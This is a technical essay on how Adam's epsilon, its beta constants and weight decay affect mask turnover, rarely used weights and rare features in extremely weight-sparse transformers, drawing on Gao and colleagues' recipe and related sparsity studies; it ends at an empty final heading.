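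Rarely used weights, which are nonzero but seldom receive a gradient, need separate treatment from masked-out weights. A masked-out weight is zero, but it can still receive a large gradient at every step because the gradient doesn't depend directly on the weight's own value. Adam keeps updating its moment estimates, m and v, for both kinds of weight.

### One isolated gradient

Suppose a nonzero weight has gone without a gradient for so long that both of its moments are near zero. It then receives a single gradient g, followed by more zeros. With β1 at 0.9 and β2 at 0.95, the moments k steps later are

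$$m_k = 0.1\,g \times 0.9^k, \qquad \sqrt{v_k} = 0.224\,|g| \times 0.975^k$$

The first moment fades faster than √v, so each step is about 92% as long as the one before. If ε is negligible, the weight moves a total of

$$\eta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.447 \times 0.923^k \approx 5.8\,\eta$$

The size of g has cancelled, so a gradient of one millionth moves the weight as far as a gradient of 1.

If ε is much larger than g, the denominator of every step is about ε. The successive values of m add up to g, so the weight moves about η × g/ε in total. The table gives the total movement in multiples of η, including the cases in between.

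| Isolated gradient | ε = 1e-8 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 0.85 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 5.8 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |

When ε is negligible, Adam moves a weight further per gradient if its gradients are rare. A weight that receives the same gradient at every step moves about η per gradient, while one that receives a single isolated gradient moves 5.8η. At PyTorch's default β2 of 0.999, the isolated gradient would move the weight about 32η, because one gradient raises v so little that Adam barely shortens the steps.

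When ε is far larger than √v for every weight, the gradient part of the update becomes ηm/ε, which is SGD with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε. Doubling both η and ε then changes only the weight decay, which PyTorch multiplies by η. β2 no longer matters, and β1 only affects how Adam spreads each gradient's effect over time.

It's unclear which behavior is better for a sparse model. A small ε lets the model learn features that matter on few tokens, such as the embedding of a rare word. But a gradient estimated from a handful of tokens is noisy, and a small ε turns that noise into full-sized steps.

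### Rare inputs mostly produce small gradients

Isolated gradients are unusual because training adds up gradients over a whole batch. With a hypothetical batch of 100,000 tokens, an input that is active on one token in 10,000 is active about ten times per batch, so its weights receive a gradient at nearly every step. Gaps appear only for much rarer inputs. For example, an input active on one token in a million is inactive in about nine batches out of ten.

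But if the training code averages the loss over tokens, the ten active tokens contribute little to the average. The resulting gradient is smaller than that of an equally strong input that is always active, by a factor ranging from 100 if the tokens' contributions have random signs to 10,000 if they all have the same sign. So for most rarely used weights, the gradient is small but not zero. Adam with ε at 1e-8 largely removes this size difference in the updates, while an ε much larger than the gradients preserves it.

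No value of ε helps a weight whose gradient is exactly zero. In the models of Gao and colleagues, a neuron that is never among the quarter of activations that the model keeps passes no gradient to its incoming weights. A neuron that is occasionally kept passes some gradient, but a large ε would slow its recovery. This could be one reason these models have many dead neurons, but the ablation of ε measured only the loss, not the number of dead neurons.

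### When can a masked-out weight return?

Gao and colleagues don't state a condition for a masked-out weight to return, but one follows from their algorithm. The weight starts each step at zero, where weight decay has no effect, so after the AdamW update its absolute value is the length of a single Adam step. The weight joins the network only if

$$\eta\,\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} > \theta$$

where θ is the mask threshold. (The rule that guarantees each neuron four nonzero values can let a smaller weight in.)

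The mask resets the weight each time it fails to become active, so small steps never add up. Methods that preserve the values of masked-out weights don't have this limitation. Gao and colleagues mention one, Top-KAST, which keeps the dense weights in CPU memory.

The next table gives the length of a masked-out weight's step in multiples of η. The weight returns if this number is larger than θ/η.

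| Gradient of the masked-out weight | Negligible ε | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Constant at 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Constant at 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Size 1, random sign at each step | about 0.23 | about 0.21 |
| Size 0.1, random sign | about 0.23 | about 0.11 |
| Size 0.01, random sign | about 0.23 | about 0.02 |

With a negligible ε, the ratio of |m| to √v measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction. It is 1 for a constant gradient and can't exceed 1.16 at these values of β1 and β2. The ratio doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient has a better chance of returning than one with a large gradient that keeps changing sign.

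With ε at 0.1, the step also depends on the gradient's size. In the table, a gradient of 0.1 with a random sign produces a larger step than a constant gradient of 0.01. The optimizer is then more likely to select connections that strongly affect the loss now than connections with a weak but reliable effect. The weak but reliable connections probably include many that are useful on only a few tokens.

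A negligible ε has its own drawback at extreme sparsity. At a density of 1/1000, there are 999 masked-out weights for each kept one. Suppose the gradients of the masked-out weights are pure noise, independent across steps and weights. About one in 1000 of these weights would still take a step longer than roughly 0.7η, enough to fill every place in the mask. The threshold therefore can't settle below about 0.7η, and the mask removes any kept weight smaller than that, however useful. If the noisy gradients have a typical size of 0.01, raising ε to 0.1 lowers this limit to about 0.07η.

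Gao and colleagues don't explain why such a large ε works, but one plausible reason is that it keeps noise out of the mask. However, one of their findings suggests that some noise near the threshold does little harm. The model isn't especially sensitive to approximate selection of the largest weights, as long as the last few steps of training use exact selection. An approximate method makes most of its mistakes near the threshold, where it swaps one small weight for another. Approximate selection did hurt in some early experiments, where it treated groups of weights that coincided with rows of the matrix and so imposed an unintended structure on the mask.

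### How the learning rate controls turnover

In the condition above, the step is proportional to the learning rate η. The threshold θ depends on the sizes of the kept weights, which usually take many steps to change. A sudden rise in η therefore lets more masked-out weights return, and a sudden fall lets fewer return. If ε is negligible and θ is above 1.16η, none can return.

Under the sharkfin schedule, the longest possible step grows quickly relative to the threshold near the end of annealing. As the density falls from 1/100 to 1/1000, in less than half a percent of training, the 1/√L0 factor raises η 3.2-fold. If the weights stay Gaussian with the same spread, the threshold rises only 1.3-fold, so the longest possible step grows about 2.5-fold relative to it. Afterwards η declines toward zero while the kept weights remain, so fewer and fewer masked-out weights can return. On this estimate,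 kept and masked-out weights should swap places most often around the end of annealing, and the mask should barely change late in training.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a mask can improve after a poor start. Gao and colleagues also tried cutting the density rapidly over the first few training steps, and the final loss was similar. Selecting weights by magnitude that early mostly reflects their random initial values, so the mask must start out close to random. Either enough useful weights returned to the mask later, or a largely random mask was enough to reach that loss.

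*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained two-layer models on simple stories with a recipe that its author describes as "almost exactly copied" from the original. However, it reduced density exponentially instead of linearly, which slightly improved the loss. If annealing lasts half the run, the last tenfold cut for the sparsest model, with a density of 1/500, would take about 19% of training, compared with 0.9% on a linear schedule. The slower cut gives masked-out weights about 20 times as many steps to return. It also removes the remaining weights more gradually, and the replication doesn't separate the two effects.

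### The ablations of epsilon and the betas

Gao and colleagues varied each of Adam's constants separately in models of width 256, 512 and 1024, and trained each version at a range of learning rates.

| Setting | Baseline | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|
| β1 | 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.95 |
| β2 | 0.95 | 0.99 and 0.999 |
| ε | 0.1 | 0.001, 0.01 and 1 |

They plot the losses but don't discuss them in the text. The plot for ε covers losses up to about 1.55, while those for β1 and β2 stop at about 1.35. This suggests that a bad choice of ε can raise the loss more than a bad choice of either β, at least at some learning rates.

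The smallest alternative tested, 0.001, is 100,000 times larger than the usual 1e-8. The ablation therefore compares only large values of ε, and it can't show that a large ε is better than a conventional one.

The range of learning rates may also be too narrow to compare values of ε fairly. The tested values of ε span a factor of 1000, but the learning rates in the plots all lie between 0.01 and 1. If most gradients are much smaller than ε, the step depends on η/ε, so a tenfold larger ε needs a tenfold larger learning rate. The best learning rate for some values of ε would then lie outside the sweep, and those values would look worse than they are. If most gradients are much larger than ε, the best learning rate should hardly change with ε. Extending the sweep in both directions would therefore also show how large the gradients are compared with ε.

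The effect of the betas depends on the same comparison. With a negligible ε, one isolated gradient moves a weight by these totals:

| Changed setting | Total movement |
|---|---|
| None (β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95) | 5.8η |
| β1 = 0.8 | 5.0η |
| β1 = 0.95 | 8.8η |
| β2 = 0.99 | 10η |
| β2 = 0.999 | 32η |

With ε far above the gradients, every row would be η × g/ε.

β2 also affects how easily masked-out weights return. At 0.999, the second moment v adapts so slowly that a masked-out weight whose gradient suddenly grows can take a single step of up to 7.3η, compared with 1.16η at 0.95. Many more weights could then jump the threshold after a sudden change in the loss. A low β2 therefore makes a magnitude mask more stable when ε is small. With a large ε it matters much less.

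### Keeping only some of Adam's moments

Gao and colleagues tried to save memory by storing Adam's moments for only the most important entries, but optimization got worse under every measure of importance they tested.

The return condition may explain this. If a masked-out weight's moments aren't stored, they start from zero at every step, so its first moment is 0.1g even if its gradient has been constant for a long time. With a large ε, its step is then a tenth of what it would be with a full history. With a negligible ε, every such weight takes a step of the same size, 0.45η, because both moments come from the same single gradient. The candidates are then all tied, so selection can't separate useful connections from noise.

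This explanation is untested. The damage could have other causes, such as weights dropping in and out of the stored set, or the importance measure discarding moments still needed to update the kept weights.

Gao and colleagues list SGD, signSGD and a hybrid method as alternatives to Adam for larger models. The hybrid keeps Adam's moments for some weights and uses a memory-efficient method similar to Adafactor for the rest. signSGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same distance, so in its plain form it would produce the same ties among masked-out weights. SGD would rank them by the size of the gradient, much as Adam does when ε is large. If ε already dominates in the current recipe, replacing Adam with SGD with momentum should do little harm to training and would remove the need to store v.

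### Estimating the second moment under a mask

*STEP* (2023) deals with a related problem in N:M sparsity, where the mask keeps N of every M consecutive weights. Existing recipes for learning such masks from scratch lost accuracy, and *STEP* proposes a two-phase recipe for Adam. It first trains without a mask so that v can settle into a reliable estimate, then freezes v and learns the mask. A procedure called AutoSwitch tests whether the estimate has settled to decide when to start the second phase.

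The recipe of Gao and colleagues also starts with a dense network, but it never freezes v. With a β2 of 0.95, gradients from more than a few dozen steps ago have little effect on v, so during the sparse phase it reflects gradients from the masked network. This may be a weakness if masked gradients give unreliable estimates, as *STEP*'s design assumes. But gradients change a great deal over a run that removes 99.9% of the weights, so a frozen v would become outdated.

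A frozen v would also remove the upper limit on a masked-out weight's step. If the weight's gradient had grown tenfold since the freeze, its step would be up to ten times as large as before, which could carry it across the threshold. N:M masks usually keep far more than one weight in 1000, so the results for *STEP* are only loosely relevant to extreme sparsity.

### Are the gradients really smaller than epsilon?

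Whether 0.1 is a large ε depends on the size of the gradients, which Gao and colleagues don't report. Their clipping rule provides a clue, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual size of gradients in language models. For models with eight layers, the table compares their limit, a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 1, with the more common limit of 1 on the total length:

| Width | Hidden weights | RMS when the total length is 1 | Total length when the RMS is 1 |
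|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6 million | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
| 512 | 25 million | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 1024 | 101 million | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 2048 | 403 million | 0.00005 | 20,000 |

In the model of width 1024, a gradient of ordinary length would have an RMS of 0.0001, which is a thousandth of ε and a ten-thousandth of the clipping level. Adam would then behave almost exactly like SGD with momentum. Clipping would act only when the gradient grew 10,000-fold, yet Gao and colleagues call it essential for stability.

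Rare, enormous spikes don't explain well why training needs clipping, because the benefits of clipping them seem modest. Clipping an isolated spike to 1 only lowers the weight's total movement from 5.8η to 3.6η. It has a more noticeable effect on the steps after the spike. √v takes about 210 steps to fall back below an ε of 0.1 after a spike of 100, but about 30 after a spike of 1, and ordinary gradients have a reduced effect in the meantime.

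The gradients in the training code may be much larger than usual, as they would be if the code summed the loss over tokens instead of averaging it. With the made-up batch of 100,000 tokens, a typical gradient of 0.0001 would become 10. Clipping would scale it down to 1 at every step, making ε a tenth of the typical clipped gradient. Removing the clipping would then have the same effect as lowering ε tenfold, so the clipping ablation would partly measure the effect of ε. Loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large constant so that small gradients don't round to zero in low-precision arithmetic, could also inflate the gradients if the code clips them before dividing out the constant.

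The code may instead average over only the nonzero weights. At a density of 1/1000, this would raise the RMS size by at most a factor of 32, from 0.0001 to about 0.003, still far below both 0.1 and 1.

The learning rates also suggest that gradients in this recipe are larger than 0.0001. The rates in the ablations are around 0.1, and the published curve of the sharkfin schedule peaks at about half the nominal rate, as expected if the 1/√L0 factor equals 1 at the final density. With that scaling and a final density of 1/1000, a nominal rate of 0.1 corresponds to a peak of about 0.003 while the network is still dense, which is an ordinary rate for Adam with a small ε. But if the gradients were 0.0001 and ε were 0.1, each weight would move by only about 0.000003 per step. That is about a sixtieth of the learning rate Dey and colleagues used for their dense model under standard practice, so the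 dense network would probably learn very slowly. This argument is indirect and depends on the assumed scaling of the schedule.

Anyone with the training code could resolve this by logging the RMS gradient and the share of steps on which clipping acts. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* has public code for training weight-sparse models but doesn't discuss gradient scale. The original models' weights are also public. OpenAI's release page for one of them, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, points to a repository with the weights of the others and "lightweight inference code". Computing gradients from those weights would show how large the gradients naturally are at the end of training, but not whether the original training code multiplied them by a constant.

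### Should epsilon change with density?

To keep Adam's behavior the same across models, ε should change in proportion to the typical gradient size. How ε should change with density therefore depends on whether gradients shrink as the model gets sparser, which differs between parameterizations.

SμPar keeps the activations and the error signals at the same typical size as density changes. The gradient of a weight is the product of the two, so it should stay the same size too, and ε shouldn't need to change with density. Width is different, because under μP and SμPar the gradient of a hidden weight shrinks as 1/width. The rule for the hidden layers would be

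$$\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{base}}}{m_d}$$

where m_d is the width multiplier. Dey and colleagues left ε out of their derivation, so this is an extension of their argument and not one of their results. If the base model uses an ε far below its gradients, the correction makes no practical difference.

Under standard parameterization, gradients shrink as a model with a static random mask gets sparser. In a feedforward block with density ρ, the signals shrink by a factor of about √ρ on the forward pass, and the error signals shrink by about the same factor on the backward pass. Each of the two matrices has one of these factors in its gradient, which therefore shrinks by about √ρ, or 11-fold at a density of 1/128. A fixed ε becomes 11 times larger relative to the gradients, so ε would have to shrink in proportion to √ρ to compensate. If ε is large and stays fixed, the learning rate needs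 a factor of 1/√ρ on top of the increase for the smaller number of inputs.

This can matter even at the default ε of 1e-8. Everett and colleagues discuss a dense model with 1.2 billion parameters whose gradients had shrunk to nearly 1e-8. At that size, ε halves the step. If sparsity made those gradients another 11 times smaller, the step would fall to about 0.08η. A large sparse model might therefore need an ε below the default, whereas Gao and colleagues chose one above it.

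With magnitude masking, the starting weights no longer determine the size of the gradients. The mask keeps the largest weights, which preserve more of the signal, and training can enlarge them further. The density also changes during the run, so an ε that is small compared with the dense network's gradients might be large compared with the sparse network's. Gao and colleagues use the same ε throughout. Raising it along with the learning rate as the density falls would offset the sharkfin schedule's higher learning rate for weights with small gradients, because their steps depend on η/ε.

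If a large ε is meant to keep noise out of the mask, it needs little adjustment for density. When density falls from 1/8 to 1/1000, the number of masked-out weights competing for each place in the mask rises from 7 to 999, but for Gaussian noise, the step a masked-out weight needs to enter the mask rises only from 1.5 to 3.3 times the typical noisy step.

The replication trained models with densities of 1/64, 1/200 and 1/500 and widths of 1024, 3072 and 4096, and ε isn't among its listed departures from the original recipe. So one value of ε apparently worked well enough across this range to reproduce the main result that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the replication didn't compare values of ε, so each model might have reached a lower loss with a different one.

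## What does weight decay do to weights that are rarely active?

At each step, decoupled weight decay shrinks every nonzero weight by the same proportion, whether or not the weight receives a gradient. Gradients restore the size of a frequently used weight, but a rarely used weight may get too little gradient for that, so it should end up smaller. Magnitude masking could then remove it, along with the rare feature it supports. This is a prediction from the update rule, and the closest evidence comes from dense models.

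### Shrinkage between uses

If a weight receives no gradient for n steps and its first moment has already faded, its size becomes

$$|w_{t+n}| = (1-\eta\lambda)^n\,|w_t| \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}\,|w_t|$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 0.1, a weight changed only by weight decay shrinks to 82% of its original size after 2000 steps and takes about 6900 steps to halve. With a learning rate 16 times higher, it shrinks to 4% after 2000 steps and halves in about 430.

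The sharkfin schedule reaches about 16 times its base peak at a density of 1/1000, so the higher learning rate that suits a sparse model also speeds up weight decay. This assumes PyTorch's form of AdamW, in which the full learning rate multiplies λ. In a run of 10,000 steps with a base peak of 0.001 and linear annealing over the first half, a weight that receives no gradient keeps about half its size during annealing, then 2% of what is left during the sparse half. Without the 1/√L0 factor, it would keep 88% during the sparse half.

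Adding the decay to the gradient, as common software did before AdamW, would shrink rarely active weights much faster. For a weight with no other gradient, Adam would divide the decay term by its own typical size, so the weight would move toward zero by about η per step regardless of λ. At a learning rate of 0.001 and with negligible ε, a weight of 0.1 would reach zero in roughly 100 steps.

Few useful weights go 2000 steps without any gradient. With a batch of 100,000 tokens, the input would have to stay inactive for 200 million tokens. This happens mainly to the weights of dead neurons. A rare feature more often gives its weights a small gradient at most steps, and the weight then settles where the gradient's push equals the decay:

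$$|w| = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The table gives this limit for a constant gradient and a λ of 0.1.

| Gradient | Limit on the weight, ε = 1e-8 | Limit on the weight, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.010 |

Most weights stay below these limits, because the gradient shrinks as a weight approaches its best value. The last column shows that a large ε strengthens the effect of weight decay on weights with small gradients, because it slows their growth without reducing their decay.

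If ε is far above the gradients, AdamW behaves like gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty of (λε/2)w² for each weight. With the values that Gao and colleagues use, λε is 0.01. Suppose the loss alone would hold a weight at w*, with a gradient of c(w* − w) pulling it back there. The weight then settles at

$$w = w^{*}\,\frac{c}{c+\lambda\epsilon}$$

The constant c is roughly proportional to how often the weight's input is active. If c is 1 for a weight whose input is active on every token, that weight keeps 99% of its best value. A weight whose input is active on one token in 100 keeps 50%, and one whose input is active on one token in 1000 keeps 9%. With a small ε, √v replaces ε in the formula. Because √v is small for a rarely used weight, decay shrinks the weight less.

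### When would the mask remove a rare feature?

Weight decay alone can't change which weights the mask keeps. It multiplies every kept weight by the same factor, so their order by magnitude stays the same. The order changes because gradient updates offset the decay for some weights and not others.

The risk to rarely active weights is probably greatest during annealing, when the mask keeps fewer weights and removes the smallest even if nothing replaces them. If a matrix's weights are Gaussian, cutting it to a density of 1/1000 removes every weight smaller than about 3.3 standard deviations. A weight at four standard deviations would survive that cut, but not if it received no gradient and weight decay halved it during annealing while gradients maintained the size of the other weights.

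After annealing, the number of places in the mask is constant, so a kept weight usually loses its place only when a masked-out weight takes a single step larger than the kept weight's magnitude. At a density of 1/1000 with a negligible ε, noise alone can produce enough steps of about 0.7 times the learning rate to fill the mask. At a learning rate of 0.016, a weight of 0.1 that receives no gradients would decay to that size, about 0.011, in about 1400 steps.

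A kept weight has a large advantage over a masked-out one, however. Suppose the mask threshold is θ. A kept weight of that size holds steady if |m|/(√v + ε) is λθ. A masked-out weight has to reach θ in a single step, so it needs a ratio of θ/η, which is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{\theta/\eta}{\lambda\theta} = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}$$

With a learning rate of 0.016 and a λ of 0.1, this factor is 625. A rare feature can therefore keep its place with a gradient much too weak to regain it. Decay puts only weights with very weak gradient support at risk of removal, but a removed weight is unlikely to return.

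Decay also lowers the threshold for keeping a weight, because it shrinks the smallest kept weights by up to 0.16% per step in this example. It doesn't change the steps of masked-out weights, so a larger λ should make connections switch between kept and masked out more often.

Some of this turnover is useful. A dead neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have zero gradients but occupy places that other weights could use. Decay gradually shrinks them until the mask can reassign those places. The rule that guarantees each neuron four nonzero values works against this. Gao and colleagues suspect that it artificially keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, which could make a random sample of neurons look harder to interpret than it should.

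### Evidence from rare tokens

In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) tested whether weight decay harms a language model's predictions of rare tokens. They used AdamW to train four dense models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, with five random seeds and weight decay (λ) of up to 2. They averaged the loss in two ways. The ordinary average counts every token in the text equally, so common tokens dominate it. The balanced average computes a loss for each vocabulary entry, then counts all entries equally.

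| λ | Ordinary training loss | Balanced training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary loss by a third and multiplied the balanced loss by about 2.5. The models also learned rare tokens more slowly as λ increased. A developer who tracked only the ordinary loss would miss most of this harm.

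Total decay in these runs was small. The learning rate peaked at 0.00005 and followed a cosine schedule for 10,000 steps, so a weight without gradients would lose about 22% of its size at a λ of 1 and 2.5% at a λ of 0.1. In the sharkfin example above, such a weight loses 98% during the sparse half alone. If the effect depends on total decay, it could harm an extremely sparse model much more.

But the experiment differs from sparse training in important ways. The models read the same 25,000 reviews about 26 times, and the losses are so low that they mostly measure memorization. The rarest tokens occur only one to three times in the data. The experiment also defines rarity by the token the model has to predict. The output weights for a rare token receive some gradient at every position, because the model also learns when not to predict it, whereas the weights of a rarely active input receive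 no gradient while it is off.

Pinto and colleagues support their result with a theoretical model in which tokens below a certain frequency are never learned, and stronger decay raises this cutoff. The model uses a penalty on squared weights, whereas their experiments use AdamW, which has decoupled decay. The model still fits AdamW fairly well when ε is large, because the decay then acts as a penalty on squared weights.

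One result suggests that sparse training doesn't erase many rare features. Gao and colleagues compared losses on individual tokens and found a correlation of 0.93 between a sparse and a dense model, against 0.94 between two dense models with different random seeds. If many rare features had been erased, the sparse model should have unusually high losses on a distinctive set of tokens, which would lower the correlation. The comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, because most of the data points come from common tokens. Grouping the losses by token frequency and repeating the comparison at several values of λ would be a more sensitive test.

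Rare tokens may also matter little in these models. Their vocabulary has only 2048 tokens, so most of them probably occur often. A separate dense table supplies the basic frequencies of token pairs, so the sparse weights don't have to store them, and the mask can't remove an entry from that table however rarely the pair occurs. The features most at risk are probably internal ones, such as a neuron for an unusual piece of Python syntax, which token counts would not reveal.

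### Methods that keep the values of masked-out weights

In some training methods, a masked-out weight counts as zero in the network's computation but keeps a stored value that continues to change. Applying decay to those weights makes the mask more stable, whereas under Gao and colleagues' scheme it probably makes the mask less stable.

In *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained networks in which two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero. They started with the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients with the masked network and applies them to all the stored weights. The gradient for a masked-out weight is only approximate, because it is computed with that weight set to zero. These approximate gradients make the stored values drift, and weights enter and leave the mask too often.

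Their remedy, SR-STE, adds a decay term for masked-out weights only:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(g_t + \lambda_W\,(1-M_t)\,w_t\right)$$

M_t is 1 for a kept weight and 0 for a masked-out one, and λ_W is separate from AdamW's λ. The extra term pulls masked-out weights toward zero, so they tend to stay masked out. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, accuracy rose from 69.9% without the term to 71.2% with λ_W = 0.0002. With a slightly negative λ_W, which pushes masked-out weights away from zero, accuracy fell to 68.5% and the mask changed the most. The mask also changed quickly during warmup, as the learning rate rose from 0 to 0.1.

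Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to transformer feedforward layers in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* and found that the effect of the decay depends on where it enters the update. If the decay is added to the gradient, as it was before AdamW, Adam rescales it, so it acts more strongly on weights with small gradients.

The researchers measured the flip rate, the share of mask entries that change in one step. They argue that in a healthy run it rises early, as training explores different connections, and then falls toward zero. Without masked decay, the flip rate stayed too high. On BERT-base, a language model, applying decay to the gradients lowered it, but applying decay directly to the weights did not.

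The proposed explanation is that two groups of weights can be nearly tied in size, so the mask switches back and forth between them. Uniform decay shrinks both groups alike and leaves them tied, whereas decay applied through the gradient shrinks the weights with smaller gradients faster, which breaks the tie.

The same λ_W produces very different decay strengths when applied through the gradient and when applied directly to the weights. Through the gradient, the effective decay is λ_W/(√v + ε). If √v is 0.00001, a λ_W of 0.000006 acts like a direct decay of 0.6, which is 100,000 times its nominal value. A fair comparison therefore needs a much larger λ_W for direct decay. Hu and colleagues used an extremely large one for a related plot of individual blocks of weights.

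The next table gives results for both methods with half of the weights in the sparse layers at zero. Higher scores are better.

| Model and measure | No masked decay | With masked decay | Dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image accuracy (Zhou and colleagues) | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| Transformer-base, translation score (Hu and colleagues) | 24.98 | 25.94 | 26.15 |
| BERT-base, average language-understanding score (Hu and colleagues) | 77.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |

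Too much masked decay also hurts. In the translation model, the score rose with λ_W and then fell again, because a mask that freezes early can't find better connections. The best λ_W varied about a thousandfold across transformers, from 0.000001 for the translation model to 0.002 for a small image model. To avoid full training runs, Hu and colleagues try each candidate for a few steps during warmup and choose one whose flip rate is 60% to 95% of the dense model's. (A dense model has no mask, so they compute the one it would have after each step.)

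Gao and colleagues' scheme is an extreme case of masked decay. If ηλ_W equals 1 in the SR-STE formula, each step erases the stored value of a masked-out weight and leaves only the newest update, which is equivalent to resetting the weight to zero. In Zhou and colleagues' image experiments, ηλ_W was at most about 0.00002. By Hu and colleagues' standard, complete resetting might freeze the mask too early, which fits Gao and colleagues' belief that their method explores masks inefficiently. A partial reset would let small, consistent updates add up, but at a density of 1/1000 it would also let noise add up in 999 masked-out weights for each kept one.

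Gao and colleagues couldn't use the tie-breaking version unchanged. Their ε is 0.1 and their gradients are much smaller, so √v + ε is nearly the same for every weight, and weight decay added to the gradient shrinks all weights at almost the same rate.

### The ablation of λ

Gao and colleagues compared their λ of 0.1 with 0.03 and 0.3, using the same widths and learning-rate sweeps as in their ablation of ε. The highest plotted loss is about 1.4, lower than the highest in the ε ablation, so loss was probably less sensitive to λ than to ε over the values they tried.

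The ablation varies λ over a tenfold range and the learning rate η over a wider one. Because the decay per step is ηλ, each curve also tests many rates of decay. If ηλ matters most, the best learning rate at a λ of 0.3 should be about a tenth of the best rate at 0.03. If the best learning rate is the same at both, the learning rate matters mainly through the size of the gradient steps.

The ablation reports only the ordinary loss, so a flat result would not show that decay is harmless to rare features. In Pinto and colleagues' experiment, increasing λ from 0 to 0.3 raised the ordinary loss by only 0.003 but the balanced loss by four times as much.

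### How should λ change with density?

If the learning rate rises as a model gets sparser and λ stays the same, decay speeds up in proportion. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, offer a way to judge whether this matters. They show that AdamW's weights are a moving average of recent updates. Writing u_t for the Adam ratio m̂/(√v̂ + ε), the update becomes

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

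The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate η of 0.001 and a λ of 0.1, this timescale is 10,000 steps. Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the training data, stays roughly constant as the model and dataset grow. λ should therefore fall as the dataset grows, because each pass takes more steps, and rise as the model grows under μP, because μP lowers the learning rate.

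The same argument applied to density reverses the adjustment for model size, because the learning rate rises as density ρ falls. The table starts from the dense values above. Each cell gives two results, the first for a learning rate that scales as 1/√ρ and the second for one that scales as 1/ρ.

| Density | Increase in η | Timescale if λ stays at 0.1 | λ that keeps the timescale at 10,000 steps |
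|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 10,000 steps | 0.1 |
| 1/8 | 2.8× or 8× | 3500 or 1250 steps | 0.035 or 0.0125 |
| 1/128 | 11× or 128× | 880 or 78 steps | 0.0088 or 0.00078 |
| 1/1000 | 32× or 1000× | 320 or 10 steps | 0.0032 or 0.0001 |

With the 1/ρ rule and an unchanged λ, updates to a model at a density of 1/1000 would decay away in about ten steps, so a feature would need gradients every few steps to persist. The worked case for SμPar has the same problem because its hidden layers have a peak learning rate of 0.259 at a density of 1/128. With a λ of 0.1, that would give a timescale of 39 steps. The embeddings, with a learning rate of 0.0162, would decay 16 times more slowly under the same λ.

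There is also an argument for leaving λ alone. If a weight's gradients were pure noise and ε were negligible, random steps and decay would balance at a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

When η grows as 1/ρ and λ is fixed, this size grows as 1/√ρ. That matches the larger initial weights in SμPar, which keep the scale of a layer's output constant as its inputs become fewer. Reducing λ in proportion to ρ keeps ηλ, and therefore the timescale, constant, but the size then grows as 1/ρ. At a density of 1/128, the layer's output would eventually be about 11 times too large.

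The same conflict arises when a dense model gets wider, and there the evidence favors preserving the timescale. Wang and Aitchison found that μP's learning-rate scaling breaks down as training progresses unless you scale weight decay too. SμPar extends μP's scaling to density, so it could also break down in runs longer than Dey and colleagues' short sweeps. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and Aitchison's result concerns model and dataset size.

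For a model whose density falls during training, one could scale the decay term by only the ordinary warmup-and-decay schedule, without the 1/√L0 factor. In the 10,000-step example, a weight without gradients would then keep 88% of its size during the sparse half instead of 2%. This would better preserve rare features, but the weights of dead neurons would also stay in the mask longer.

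## How do badly tuned settings distort comparisons, and how should a new model be tuned?

A sparse model trained with settings tuned for a dense model usually performs worse than it could, so part of the published gap between sparse and dense models is probably due to tuning. The size of that part is unknown for extremely sparse transformers, but for a 90% sparse BERT, a better recipe closed more than half of the gap on most tasks.

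### How common is the reuse of dense settings?

Dey and colleagues call it standard practice to train sparse models with the dense model's settings. They cite 14 studies of fixed sparsity that did this, and the studies usually mention it only in an appendix. Researchers reuse the settings because a separate search at every sparsity level would multiply the tuning work, and sparse methods often add settings of their own.

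Studies of changing masks usually reuse the dense settings too, both for their own method and for the fixed random mask they compare it with. This probably favors the changing mask, because the RigL test suggests that a changing mask needs a smaller increase in learning rate than a fixed one. If so, the dense rate is further from the fixed mask's best rate than from the changing mask's.

### Are sparse models undertrained?

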